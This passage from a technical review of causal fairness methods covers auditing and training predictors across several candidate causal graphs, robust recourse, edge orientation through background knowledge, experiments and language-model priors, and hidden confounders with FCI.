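| Indirect discrimination against non-white defendants (COMPAS) | 0.096, −0.018, −0.064 | 0.005 | 0.096 |

To show that a system discriminates, an auditor needs the lowest value to be above zero, as it is for the construction company. To clear a system, the auditor needs the worst value to be within some tolerance. The average is not enough for either purpose. In the COMPAS example it is almost zero because positive values from some graphs cancel out negative values from others, even though both indicate discrimination.

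### One predictor for several causal models

In *When Worlds Collide*, Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017) trained a single predictor to be approximately fair under several complete causal models, which they call worlds. Experts may disagree about which edges exist, how to separate a variable's signal from its noise, or which paths count as unfair. In one example, a university predicts which students will graduate on time. Race may affect whether a student needs a job, and a job leaves less time for study, but people may dispute whether race also affects study directly.

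Each world has its own counterfactuals, so exact counterfactual fairness becomes harder to achieve with every world on the list. Russell and colleagues note that, in the limit, only a constant predictor is fair in all of them. (An equivalence class can be less demanding, because changing A leaves its definite non-descendants unchanged in every member.) They therefore let the prediction for a person change by up to ε:

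$$|f(x_{a}, a) - f(x_{a'}, a')| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x_a$ stands for the person's actual attributes and $x_{a'}$ for their attributes if A had been $a'$. If the counterfactual is a distribution, the inequality must hold with probability at least 1 − δ.

During training, each world adds a penalty equal to the amount by which the change exceeds ε, or zero if it doesn't. The tolerance applies to each world separately, so a good result in one world cannot make up for a bad result in another. With a large enough weight on the penalties, the method works much like the worst-case penalties described earlier.

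Russell and colleagues argue against finding a fair predictor for each world and averaging them, because the average may be unfair in every world. In the earlier test score example, the fair predictor is X − αA if A affects the score X, and X itself if X affects A. Their average is X − αA/2. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises this prediction by α/2 if A affects X and lowers it by α/2 if X affects A.

The experiments used the law school data and COMPAS, with two worlds for each. On COMPAS, with strict settings of δ, the method was clearly more accurate than a constant predictor and came close to the unfair model's accuracy as ε increased. The COMPAS worlds differ in whether certain arrows into the risk score exist, and the law school worlds differ in how they represent unmeasured factors, so neither test involves reversing an edge.

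A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS objected in published comments that the method still needs a finite list of known candidate models, and asked where the list would come from. A discovery algorithm can supply such a list for edge directions.

### Auditing over a pool of discovered graphs

Valério and colleagues use discovered graphs to audit a model that someone has already trained. They call the procedure CF-GU, for counterfactual fairness with graph uncertainty. It has five steps:

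1. Draw many new datasets from the training data by sampling rows with replacement (bootstrapping). Run the discovery algorithm BOSS on each, together with any background knowledge.
2. List every DAG in each resulting class and put them all in one pool.
3. Find the share p of DAGs in the pool that contain each arrow, and compute its entropy, $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Average this over all arrows that appear at least once. The result is 0 if all the DAGs agree and 1 if every arrow appears in exactly half of them.
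4. Fit linear equations to each DAG, using the resampled data that produced it. Compute a counterfactual for each person in the test set and run the model on it.
5. For each DAG, compute the positive switch rate, which is the share of negative decisions that become positive when A changes, and the corresponding negative switch rate. Report the mean over the pool and an interval that contains the middle 95% of the values.

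The first test used simulated data in which A affects a feature X1. The audited models use X1 and another feature, X2, but not A. The table shows how often logistic regression changed a negative decision to a positive one when A changed from 0 to 1.

| Knowledge supplied | DAGs in pool | Entropy | Positive switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 0.766 | 0.205 | 0 to 0.600 |
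| A comes before X1 and X2 | 109 | 0.367 | 0.579 | 0.500 to 0.667 |
| A does not affect X1 (false) | 209 | 0.535 | 0.004 | 0 to 0.067 |

Without background knowledge, the interval correctly shows that the model could be fair or very unfair. The mean of 0.205 is much less informative. The 327 DAGs came from 100 resampled datasets and only two CPDAGs. Both the total and the entropy match a pool in which 91 runs returned A – X1 – X2, which represents three DAGs, and nine returned a triangle, which represents six. In that pool, A affects X1 in 118 DAGs, where the switch rate is about 0.58. In another 200, A affects neither feature and the switch rate is zero. The mean falls between these two groups, which imply opposite conclusions about fairness, and hardly any graph has a switch rate close to it.

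The pool also gives more weight to larger classes. The nine triangles make up 9% of the runs but 54 of the 327 DAGs, or 17%. The effect is small here but could dominate a larger audit. With ten variables, a class in which every pair is joined has 3,628,800 members, while an undirected chain has ten. A single run that returned the fully joined class would outweigh 99 runs that returned the chain, although a larger class means only that the data fix fewer edge directions.

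Giving each run the same total weight would solve that problem but would not determine the weights within a class. In the class A – X1 – X2, A affects X1 in one of the three DAGs but under one of A's two possible parent sets, so the average switch rate is about 0.19 if the auditor weights DAGs equally and 0.29 if the auditor weights parent sets equally. The data give no reason to prefer either weighting.

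An interval that covers the middle 95% of the pool can leave out the true graph. Suppose 50 variables form an undirected chain with A at one end. The class has 50 DAGs, one for each variable that the arrows could start from, and A affects other variables only if they start from A. That is 2% of the pool, so an interval that drops the top 2.5% would contain only zero. If A is sex or race, the DAG it leaves out is probably the most plausible one. Reporting the minimum and maximum over the pool avoids this.

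Valério and colleagues suggest that if entropy falls when an auditor adds knowledge, the data support that knowledge. Their simulation is a counterexample, because forbidding the real arrow from A to X1 lowered the entropy from 0.766 to 0.535 and produced a confident but wrong finding of no discrimination. Fixing an edge's direction removes DAGs from the equivalence class whether the direction is right or wrong.

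### COMPAS and Adult

Valério and colleagues used COMPAS to audit three models that predict reoffending without using race. They assumed that race, age and sex come before the other variables and that no edges join the three. If the white defendants predicted not to reoffend were black, the prediction would change for 27% of them under logistic regression, 29% under gradient boosting and 42% under a random forest. The intervals were narrow, with the random forest's running from 41.7% to 42.3%.

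We can learn little about undirected edges from these intervals. Under these assumptions, nothing in the graph causes race, so all the DAGs in a class imply the same total effect of race on every other variable. With linear equations, each defendant's counterfactual is therefore the same across all the DAGs in a class. The remaining variation comes from differences between the resampled datasets, including differences in the classes that BOSS found in them.

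The assumptions also exclude the edges that mattered most in the analysis by Binkytė and colleagues, where reversing the edge between race and age changed the sign of indirect discrimination. High confidence in the CF-GU result is therefore justified only if race has no causal connection to age or sex in these records. CF-GU also assumes no hidden common causes.

On the Adult census records, the audit without background knowledge suggested no discrimination, with high uncertainty. After Valério and colleagues put sex, age, race and native country first in the causal order and ruled out edges among them, the audit found discrimination against women with high confidence. But they used only ten resampled datasets, too few to estimate a 95% interval well. Their table also lists 29 different CPDAGs and only 16 DAGs for the audit with background knowledge, which is impossible because ten runs can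 return at most ten CPDAGs. The COMPAS table also has 29, so this may be a copying error.

### Weighting graphs by how well they fit

A more principled average might give more weight to graphs that fit the data better. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalGuard*, do this when estimating the effects of treatments. They ask a language model how likely each variable is to be a direct cause of each other variable, and draw candidate DAGs from these prior probabilities. After using independence tests to remove edges, they weight each graph G by

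$$w(G) \propto \exp(\text{BIC}(G)) \times P_{\text{prior}}(G)$$

where BIC is the Bayesian information criterion, on a scale where higher is better. Graphs that require the same adjustment set share one estimate, which receives their combined weight.

Singh and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the data outweigh the prior if the graphs that give the right answer score increasingly better than the rest. But they acknowledge that BIC may be unable to separate Markov equivalent graphs. Within an equivalence class, it cancels out:

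$$\frac{w(G_1)}{w(G_2)} = \frac{P_{\text{prior}}(G_1)}{P_{\text{prior}}(G_2)}$$

Suppose the lender knows that approval came last, so only the chain and the fork remain. If the language model gives a probability of 0.8 that religion affects district and 0.4 that district affects religion, the chain gets twice the weight of the fork. The average effect of religion is then 0.16, which is wrong in both graphs and would stay the same even with data on a million applicants.

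*CausalGuard*'s default settings would exclude the chain because they place all other variables before the treatment. This is sensible for a medical trial but not for the effect of religion or sex. A user can mark some variables as coming after the treatment, but doing so requires knowing the edge directions that are in doubt.

The method also produces intervals with a guaranteed coverage rate. The guarantee holds even if every candidate graph is wrong, because it applies to a noisy weighted estimate rather than the true effect. In two benchmarks with known effects, 90% intervals contained the true effect 99.9% and 97.1% of the time. But in a simulation with 100 records and an ambiguous structure, interval width varied by 38% depending on the prior.

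### Confidence intervals after choosing a graph

Many analysts pick the best-fitting graph and report its 95% confidence interval. Zhao (2026) shows in *How long must an honest confidence interval be after causal discovery?* that such intervals can contain the true effect much less than 95% of the time.

Zhao's main example has the following structure, translated here to the lender. Suppose the records include the religion of each applicant's parents, which affects the applicant's religion but has no direct effect on district or approval. If district also affects religion, the applicant's religion is an unshielded collider, and district is independent of the parents' religion. If religion affects district, the two are dependent. The data can therefore orient the edge between religion and district, but weak links can make the test unreliable:

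- **The link between religion and district is weak.** The two graphs then imply similar effects, so choosing the wrong one causes only a small error. But this error can be as large as the normal sampling error, which the interval is designed to cover.
- **The influence of the parents' religion is weak.** The two graphs are then almost Markov equivalent, but their effects can still be far apart.

Zhao calls the weak edge benign in the first case and malignant in the second, but even in the benign case, an analyst's intervals can contain the true effect less often than they should. In a linear version of that case with Gaussian noise, Zhao considers an analyst who tests the independence that each graph implies and picks the graph with the larger p-value. For one choice of coefficients, the analyst's 95% intervals contain the true effect at most 89% of the time in the worst case, even in large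 samples. If the analyst keeps one graph unless a test rejects it, the figure is at most 73%.

In the malignant case, a single interval valid for both graphs has to contain both effects, so it can't shrink to a point as the sample grows. Zhao classifies 14,302 of 26,988 combinations of a five-variable graph and a weak edge as malignant and 8,426 as benign. In the other 4,260, the effect is identifiable without the weak edge, but the same problem appears in nearby models.

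A simple alternative is to report a separate interval for each possible adjustment set. Zhao proves that, in linear Gaussian models, at least one of these intervals contains the true effect 95% of the time or more. The proof assumes that the true graph is among the candidates and that the outcome does not affect the other variables.

For the lender's 1,000 applicants, the interval for the effect of religion is roughly 0.18 to 0.30 if religion has no parents and −0.07 to 0.07 if district is its parent. A single interval covering both would run from −0.07 to 0.30 and include values such as 0.12 that fall in neither interval. With a million applicants, the two intervals would each be less than 0.005 wide, but the gap between them would remain. Reporting them separately shows the auditor which part of the uncertainty more data can reduce.

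### Advice for people whom a model rejects

Recourse is advice about what a person could change to reverse an unfavourable decision. Like an audit, it depends on counterfactuals, but the important edges are those around the features the person can change. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) give the example of a mortgage applicant whose records don't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest successful action in each graph fails in the other. Changing both takes slightly more effort but works in both graphs.

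Their method lists every DAG in a given class and fits flexible equations to each one, using Gaussian processes. These also measure how uncertain the fitted equations are. An action passes in a graph if the model's predicted score h after the action satisfies

$$E[h] \ge 0.5 + \gamma \, \text{SD}[h]$$

where 0.5 is the score needed for approval and SD is the standard deviation. In their main tests, γ is 2. Worst-Case Recourse searches for the cheapest action that passes in every graph. Graph-Weighted Recourse requires it to pass only in graphs that together have a chosen share of the total weight, such as 80%.

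Sometimes no action passes in every graph. Suppose the applicant can change only their savings, and the model uses only debt. If an undirected edge joins the two, the class contains a graph in which debt affects savings. In that graph, changing savings has no effect on debt, so it cannot change the model's output. The worst-case method then cannot recommend any action, even if savings do reduce debt in reality.

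Li, Sinnott and colleagues built a 20-variable example of this with 100 rejected people and 20 possible DAGs. Worst-Case Recourse found advice for none of them. The weighted method found advice for 38, 95 and 100 people when the action had to pass in 90%, 80% and 60% of the graphs. All the advice worked in the true graph, but they designed the example to show how strict the worst-case requirement can be.

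In less contrived simulations, the relaxed requirement often led to bad advice. The table shows results for 1,000 rejected people per test, with the graphs weighted equally.

| Variables | Must pass in every graph: advised | Of whom it worked for | Must pass in 80% of graphs: advised | Of whom it worked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 906 | 896 | 925 | 882 |
| 10 | 548 | 507 | 688 | 349 |
| 20 | 341 | 251 | 436 | 184 |

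With 20 variables, the relaxed method advised 95 more people but helped 67 fewer. An action can fail in four of the 20 DAGs in the class, and the true graph may be one of those four. All 436 actions passed a second check on new samples from the fitted models, so that check did not detect the failures.

The worst-case method also failed for 90 of the 341 people it advised, although the true graph was among the candidates. It had estimated the equations from only 128 records, and some actions had passed the first check by luck. Only 229 of the 341 passed the second check. Advice that is robust to the choice of graph can therefore fail because of errors in the equations.

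Averaging the scores over the graphs did much worse. In a three-variable test with known equations, the researchers accepted any action whose average score was at least 0.5. This produced advice for 99.3% of people, but the advice worked for only 4.0% of those advised, because high scores in some graphs offset a rejection in the true one. Requiring approval in every graph produced advice for 91.7% of people, and all of it worked.

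Weighting the graphs unequally can help or harm. In another 20-variable test, with 500 people and an 80% requirement, the researchers advised 205 people when they used equal weights, and the advice worked for 162. When they put 80% of the weight on the true graph, they advised 236 people, and the advice worked for all of them. When they put the same weight on a wrong graph, chosen because it was too optimistic, they advised 258 people, and the advice worked for only 38. They recommend that any advice come with the graph weight it achieved and a list of the graphs in which it fails.

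The choice of candidate graphs also affects how many people a method can advise. In a simulated loan study, the data left two edges undirected, which gave four DAGs. When applicants could not change their savings directly, the worst-case method advised 200 of 1,000 people, and the advice worked for 186. Requiring an action to pass in only two of the four graphs raised these numbers to 225 and 191. The researchers then let the edge between income and savings point either way as well, although the data fix its direction. This added four graphs from outside the equivalence class, and the worst-case method could then advise only 19 people instead of 200.

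## Knowledge, assumptions and experiments that settle edge directions

Ruling out a graph makes it easier to reach a conclusion that must hold in every remaining graph. Within an equivalence class, this requires knowledge of the variables, assumptions about the equations, or experiments, because more records of the same kind cannot rule out any of the graphs.

### Dates, tiers and forbidden arrows

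The simplest background knowledge is time order. An effect can't precede its cause, so knowing which of two variables came first orients any edge between them. Analysts can orient many edges at once by sorting the variables into tiers by date, but the tiers don't directly orient edges between variables in the same tier.

Analysts can also require or forbid particular arrows. When the skeleton contains an edge, forbidding one direction means requiring the other. Forbidding both is a stronger claim because it removes the edge, so the resulting graph is outside the equivalence class. Valério and colleagues did this when they ruled out edges among race, age and sex. If two of these variables are associated in the records, the analyst needs another explanation, such as how people were selected into the records.

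Dates can give the wrong edge direction when a column's date differs from the date of what it measures. For example, a bank may hold last year's income and this year's marital status. Sorting the columns by date gives income → marital status, although most of the married customers may have married ten years ago. The bank can't detect this mistake from its records, because both directions of an undirected edge fit them equally well.

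### How far to trust the root assumption

If we assume that no measured variable causes A, then every edge at A points away from it, and it is no longer uncertain which variables are descendants of A. Zuo and colleagues consider this assumption often true of real datasets and give the example of sex, which education and salary cannot cause. The assumption is hard to dispute for sex recorded at birth, since almost everything else in a loan or school record happened later.

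The assumption is weaker for other attributes. People may change religion when they marry or move. Accidents at work can cause disability, so occupation may be one of the causes of disability. Recorded race depends on who fills in the form. Moving to a new address doesn't change a person's ancestry, but it may change which race a police officer or interviewer records, in which case an arrow runs from district to recorded race.

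The assumption can mislead even when it is true. In Binkytė and colleagues' analysis of Adult, it forces sex → age and so selects the graph with substantial indirect discrimination over the one with almost none. But a person's sex does not determine when they were born. If the association between sex and age comes from who entered the sample, neither arrow is right, and the audit's result depends on a false one.

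If A does have causes, analysts can follow Kusner and colleagues' advice and treat those causes as sensitive too. The enlarged set S then has no causes outside itself, so for any outcome Y outside S,

$$P(y \mid do(s)) = P(y \mid s)$$

whichever way the edges inside S point. Suppose the lender knows that approval came last, so only the chain and the fork remain. If it treats religion and district as sensitive together, changing an applicant from a southerner of the minority faith to a northerner of the majority faith raises the chance of approval from 0.3 to 0.7 in both graphs.

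This removes the uncertainty by changing the question. The lender now knows the joint effect of religion and district, but still can't tell whether religion contributes to it. The advice is also circular, because the lender should add district only if district affects religion, and it doesn't know whether it does. Adding every possible cause avoids this problem but leaves fewer usable inputs. The bank would have to protect occupation, income and home ownership along with marital status, and could then use only inheritance.

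*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) discusses a harder case, in which the graph includes parents' race as a cause of a person's race. What a counterfactual should correct for then depends on which philosophical definition of race one adopts.

### Whether race can be a cause

Many legal and technical tests for discrimination depend on whether a person would have been treated better if their race alone had been different. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) finds this idea in audit studies, algorithmic fairness criteria and the "but for" standard of US employment law. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) notes that Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of causal graphs, supports his account of discrimination with a decision in which a court posed the same question.

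Some critics object that nobody can manipulate a person's race. Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for a combination of narrower interventions, each of which may be feasible even if the full combination is not. For example, researchers who randomise the names on job applications intervene on how employers perceive race.

*Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) raises an objection that would hold even if manipulation were possible. The counterfactual test compares people who are identical except for race. But if neighbourhood, schooling and treatment by institutions are part of what makes race the category it is, holding them equal also removes part of race. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that "discrimination" both describes an action and evaluates it. Identifying discrimination therefore requires an account of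 the social meanings behind the category and a moral theory of what is fair.

Defenders of causal models have several replies:

- **Study perception instead.** Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, describe this as the predominant view in causal inference, and report that its supporters commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment.
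- **Define membership by descent.** *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) points out that, on two recent accounts of race as a cause, a person's actual or presumed descent can stay fixed while their neighbourhood or record changes. Who counts as black or white then stays the same while those attributes vary.
- **State what race consists of.** *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* treats race as a high-level summary of more specific features. Critics can then dispute the list of features without giving up causal models.

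If A is the employer's perception of race, an applicant's name, address and school can affect it, so the root assumption fails unless an experimenter sets those cues. The analysis also excludes the effects of race on schooling and housing, because they precede the employer's perception. If district is partly constitutive of race, both directions that the equivalence class allows for the edge between them are wrong. This objection matters most for direct effects, which hold everything else equal. It does not affect demographic parity, which involves no intervention.

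### Orienting an edge from the shape of the noise

The construction company could not tell whether strength affects site experience because equations in both directions fitted its records with independent Gaussian noise. If the noise is not Gaussian, a linear model usually fits with independent noise in only one direction. LiNGAM, one of the algorithms Binkytė and colleagues compared, relies on this.

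Suppose that, among women, strength X is one unit above or below average with equal probability. Experience is Y = X + N, where N is an independent shock of +1 or −1. The four equally likely cases are:

| X | N | Y | Residual from predicting Y: Y − X | Residual from predicting X: X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

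Regressing Y on X leaves the shock N, which is independent of X. Regressing X on Y leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with Y, as least-squares residuals always are, but not independent of it, because the residual is zero whenever Y is 2 or −2 and never zero when Y is 0. Only X → Y therefore passes the independence test. The company would then know that men's lead in experience, with strength held fixed, is the figure for the graph in which strength affects experience.

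Ni gives the general reason. If Y = bX + N, a reverse regression with slope a leaves the residual

$$X - aY = (1-ab)X - aN$$

Both Y and this residual are mixtures of X and N. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two linear mixtures of the same independent variables can be independent only if every variable that enters both is Gaussian. With more than two variables, a version called DirectLiNGAM looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals from regressing each of the others on it. It puts that variable first in the causal order, removes its contribution to the others and repeats.

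Additive-noise models extend the idea to nonlinear relationships, Y = f(X) + N, where the direction is generally identifiable even with Gaussian noise. A program fits a flexible regression in each direction and selects the one whose residuals are closer to independent of the supposed cause. Ni warns that a badly fitted regression can leave residuals that depend on the cause even in the true direction. Accurate prediction doesn't identify the direction either, because the reverse regression may also predict well.

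These methods can also fail when the noise is close to Gaussian, because it then carries little information about direction in a finite sample, or when a hidden common cause adds another term to the mixtures. Other methods assume that all noise terms have the same variance, which makes it possible to orient edges even in linear Gaussian models. But that assumption depends on the units, so standardising the columns can violate it.

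The problem is worse for categorical variables, which mostly make up fairness datasets. If nothing restricts the equations or the noise, any table of two categorical variables fits an edge in either direction. The lender's records fit a rule that puts a person in the north if $U_B < 0.2 + 0.6A$, but they fit equally well a rule that gives a person the majority faith if $U_A < 0.2 + 0.6B$.

An additive-noise test can give the wrong answer when applied to a yes-or-no attribute. Suppose income affects marital status, coded 0 or 1, and g(income) is the predicted probability of being married. The residual is either −g(income) or 1 − g(income), so its possible values change with income and it cannot be independent of income. With enough data, the test will reject the true arrow. It will reject any arrow from income into a binary sensitive attribute for the same reason, so it appears to support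 the root assumption whether or not that assumption is true.

Ni describes other restrictions for particular kinds of data, such as the order of the categories in an ordinal variable. Counts, such as the number of prior offences, can also help settle edge direction. If a count follows a Poisson distribution given its causes, its variance equals its mean when those causes don't vary, and exceeds it when they do. But hidden confounding or a non-Poisson distribution can also inflate the variance, and this approach does not cover yes-or-no variables.

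### What an experiment orients

Randomising a variable deletes every arrow into it. Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, call two DAGs interventionally equivalent if they allow the same combinations of distributions across a set of experiments. They prove that, when the original records are also available, two Markov equivalent DAGs remain equivalent after an experiment on X only if they have the same skeleton after the arrows into X are deleted. Both DAGs must then have had the same arrows into X. Randomising X therefore orients every edge between X and its neighbours, and Meek's rules may then orient more.

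Ni notes that in a class like the lender's, randomising the middle variable is enough to distinguish the chain from the other two graphs. Suppose a housing lottery assigns people to districts, and researchers later record their religion and whether they get a loan. In the reversed chain, the loan decision has to come before the lottery.

| | Chain A → B → C | Fork A ← B → C | Reversed chain A ← B ← C |
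|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-faith share, north and south | 50%, 50% | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
| Approval rate, north and south | 70%, 30% | 70%, 30% | 50%, 50% |

Each graph predicts a different pair of results. A lender could approve loans at random, but this would distinguish only the reversed chain from the other two graphs and would not show whether religion affects district.

The original records are still necessary. If district and religion were not associated under the lottery, religion might affect where people normally live, or the two might be unrelated. Only the records from before the lottery, which show an association, rule out the second possibility. Hauser and Bühlmann therefore require that every variable be left unrandomised in at least one dataset.

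### Choosing an experiment

Zemplenyi and Miller (2021), in *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure*, compare the choice of experiment to the game Twenty Questions, in which a good question splits the remaining possibilities evenly. An experiment divides the candidate graphs into groups that predict different results. With enough data, it reduces uncertainty by the entropy of this division,

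$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the total probability of the graphs in group k. Their procedure samples graphs from the current posterior distribution, calculates H for each possible experiment and selects the one with the highest value. After the experiment, the researchers update the probabilities and repeat the process.

The bank's undirected edges form a row, occupation – income – marital status – home ownership, and the arrows start from a different variable in each of its four DAGs. If the DAGs are equally probable, the values are:

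| Variable randomised | Groups, by the variable the arrows start from | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | occupation / income, marital status, home | 0.81 |
| Income | occupation / income / marital status, home | 1.50 |
| Marital status | occupation, income / marital status / home | 1.50 |
| Home ownership | home / occupation, income, marital status | 0.81 |

Experiments on income and marital status tie, but the one on marital status is more useful to the bank, which wants to know the descendants of marital status. That experiment would always reveal them, because the two graphs it might fail to separate, those starting from occupation and income, give marital status the same descendants. An experiment on income might leave it unclear whether marital status affects home ownership. Ni mentions work by Agrawal and colleagues (2019) on choosing experiments to learn one specified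 feature of a graph within a budget, which fits the bank's purpose better than reducing uncertainty about the whole graph.

The bank can't randomise marriage, but it doesn't have to, because an experiment on the variable at either end of an edge shows the edge's direction. A trial of income grants and a trial of subsidised mortgages would together distinguish all four graphs. The equal probabilities are arbitrary here too, but they affect only the order of the experiments, so choosing them poorly wastes money without biasing the conclusion.

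### What researchers can randomise

Randomising the name on a job application shows whether an employer's perception of race or sex affects the decision. The direction of that edge is already known, because the decision comes last. The experiment can establish direct discrimination by the employer, but it does not determine the direction of edges among an applicant's own characteristics.

Experiments cannot randomly assign sex, age, ancestry or place of birth. Mediators are easier to intervene on, because policy can change where people live, what training they receive or whether an employer sees a test score. A policy doesn't have to override all the usual causes of a variable, since Hauser and Bühlmann note that their criterion also holds when an intervention only changes how a single variable responds to its causes.

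Suppose a new rule changes who can rent in the north. In the chain, the religious mix within each district changes, but the city's overall mix stays the same. In the fork, people adopt the faith of their district, so the mix within each district stays the same. This comparison works only if the rule changes nothing else that matters, such as who moves to the city.

Conversion may also take years, so a six-month study would find that new northerners had kept their old faith, and would wrongly favour the chain. Finding no effect orients an edge only if the original association had no hidden common cause.

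### Asking a language model

A language model can supply background knowledge by answering thousands of questions about whether one variable affects another. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) cites evidence that language models judge the direction of a causal link quite well but can struggle to distinguish a causal link from a mere correlation. Its method therefore uses them only for questions about edges that discovery algorithms have already found.

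Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, ask an LLM about each undirected edge repeatedly, listing the possible answers in both orders, and keep a direction only if it gets a majority in both orders. They also discard answers that contradict the recorded independences or create a loop. Their method was substantially more accurate than existing ones across 13 benchmark datasets.

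These checks can't catch every error that matters for fairness. Both directions of the edge between religion and district are consistent with the lender's records, and a model that has learned a stereotype may repeat it every time. Lyu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that the directions they accept are correct.

Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, tested language models on artificial data modelled on the Adult dataset, in which sex and race directly affect income but age does not. Two methods that relied only on the model's answers added a false edge from age to income. Zanna and Sano attribute this partly to the model's tendency to overstate the influence of demographic variables. Their own method, which also uses statistical associations, found the edges from sex and race to income and left out the one from age, but it recovered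 fewer than half of the true edges overall.

Language models can also miss discrimination. In the case study on sex and cognitive test scores, *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* reports that graphs from language models led to the wrong verdict in 12 of 15 runs. The method with the most accurate graphs overall was wrong in all five of its runs. In three of those runs, a step that asked the model to remove weakly justified edges deleted every arrow from sex to other variables. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the error rates are weak evidence about current models.

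*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) tested newer language models on 12 fairness scenarios, each with the variables listed in five different orders. The models received only the variables' names and which attribute was sensitive. They had to identify the variables that this attribute might affect and put them in causal order. GPT-6 Astra matched the reference graph in 51 of 60 attempts, compared with 36 for the best open-weight model.

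All nine mismatches came from two scenarios with ambiguous variable names. In one, GPT-6 Astra always put employer type before weekly working hours, while the reference had the opposite order. Either order is plausible, since people may choose an employer that suits the hours they can work, or the employer may set the hours. In the other, a platform moderates posts, and the sensitive attribute is the author's primary language. Language affects "message content" if the term means what the author wrote, but perhaps not if it means a topic chosen beforehand. A moderation system restricted to non-descendants of language could use message content only under the second meaning.

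The high scores call for caution. Okanović and colleagues wrote ten of the reference graphs themselves, starting from drafts made with the help of language models, so a match with those graphs shows agreement with their assumptions. The required format also doesn't allow arrows from any listed variable into the sensitive attribute, so the test doesn't show whether a language model could help the bank determine whether income affects marital status.

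## Hidden common causes and selection bias

Background knowledge and experiments can narrow an equivalence class down to the true graph only if the class contains it. A class of DAGs over the measured variables may not contain it, because an unmeasured variable may affect two measured ones, or the records may cover only people who were selected by an earlier decision, such as those the police arrested or a firm hired.

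If an algorithm wrongly assumes that there are no hidden common causes, it may join two variables with an ordinary undirected edge, as if one affected the other, when they are associated only because they share an unmeasured cause (*Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, 2026).

### The lender's records with hidden causes

Three DAGs fit the lender's records of religion, district and approval. If X ↔ Y means that X and Y share a hidden cause, two further graphs also fit:

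- **Religion ↔ district → approval.** For example, a family's region of origin influences both its faith and where it lives.
- **Religion ← district ↔ approval.** People adopt the faith of their district, and unrecorded wealth helps people both to live in the north and to get loans.

In the second graph, moving everyone to the north would leave the approval rate at 0.5, so knowing that approval came last is no longer enough to predict a rise to 0.7.

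Two variables can also share a hidden cause when an arrow connects them. Suppose that religion affects district, and that region of origin, which is hidden, affects both. If everyone belonged to the majority faith, the share living in the north could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. Northerners already in the majority make up 0.4 of the population, and members of the minority make up another 0.5, but the records don't show where that 0.5 would live if they belonged to the majority. If everyone belonged to the minority, the share in the north could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6. The approval rate is 0.3 plus 0.4 times the share in the north, so the effect on approval of belonging to the majority rather than the minority lies between −0.08 and 0.32.

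Without hidden causes, the range was 0 to 0.24, which supported the claim that belonging to the majority never lowers the chance of approval. Once hidden causes are allowed, even that claim loses its support. The claim that any effect of religion on approval goes through district still holds, because an effect that bypassed district would make religion and approval dependent within districts.

### Partial ancestral graphs and FCI

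A partial ancestral graph (PAG) represents an equivalence class that includes graphs with hidden common causes. Each end of an edge has one of three marks. On an edge between X and Y, a tail at X means that X affects Y, directly or indirectly, in every graph of the class. An arrowhead at X means that X affects Y in none of them, and a circle means that X affects Y in some of the graphs but not others.

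The FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference) learns a PAG from independences. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, illustrate it with four variables, which can stand for another lender's records of religion, income, district and approval. Suppose that religion is independent of income, that religion is independent of approval given income and district, and that no other independences hold. FCI has three phases:

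1. Join every pair of variables by an edge with a circle at both ends. Delete the edges religion–income and religion–approval, because the data show an independence for each pair.
2. Make district a collider by the same rule as PC. This gives religion o→ district ←o income.
3. Apply orientation rules. The first works like Meek's rule 1 and gives district → approval. Another, which has no counterpart among Meek's rules, gives income → approval. If income were a collider between district and approval, religion and approval would be dependent given income and district.

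PC would return a single DAG from the same independences, with religion → district ← income and arrows from district and income to approval. The table compares what the two results support.

| Claim | PC | FCI |
|---|---|---|
| Religion affects district | Yes | Undetermined |
| Religion affects approval | Yes | Undetermined |
| Religion affects approval by a route that avoids district and income | No | No |
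| District affects approval | Yes | Yes |
| A model that uses only income is counterfactually fair | Yes | Yes |
| A model that uses only district is counterfactually fair | No | Undetermined |

PC's graph has no undirected edges, so it gives the lender no warning that the effect of religion is uncertain.

The income model is safe because every path from religion to income contains an arrowhead pointing back towards religion. Zuo and colleagues' rule of using only definite non-descendants therefore has a counterpart for PAGs. A model may use any variable for which every path from A contains an arrowhead pointing back towards A.

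Park and Lee also explain how to find arrows whose two ends have no hidden common cause, and call these arrows visible. District → approval is visible, because a hidden cause of both would make religion and approval dependent given income and district. Income → approval is not visible, so although the records show that income affects approval, they don't show by how much.

The root assumption rules out only measured causes of religion, so the circle at religion remains. To remove it, the lender must also assume that religion shares no hidden cause with another variable. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* calls these two assumptions together ancestral closure. Equating interventional fairness with demographic parity also requires ancestral closure.

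### Bounding counterfactual fairness

Even with a known graph, hidden causes can leave a fairness measure undetermined. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, estimate a range for it in four steps:

1. Run FCI on the records to get an equivalence class.
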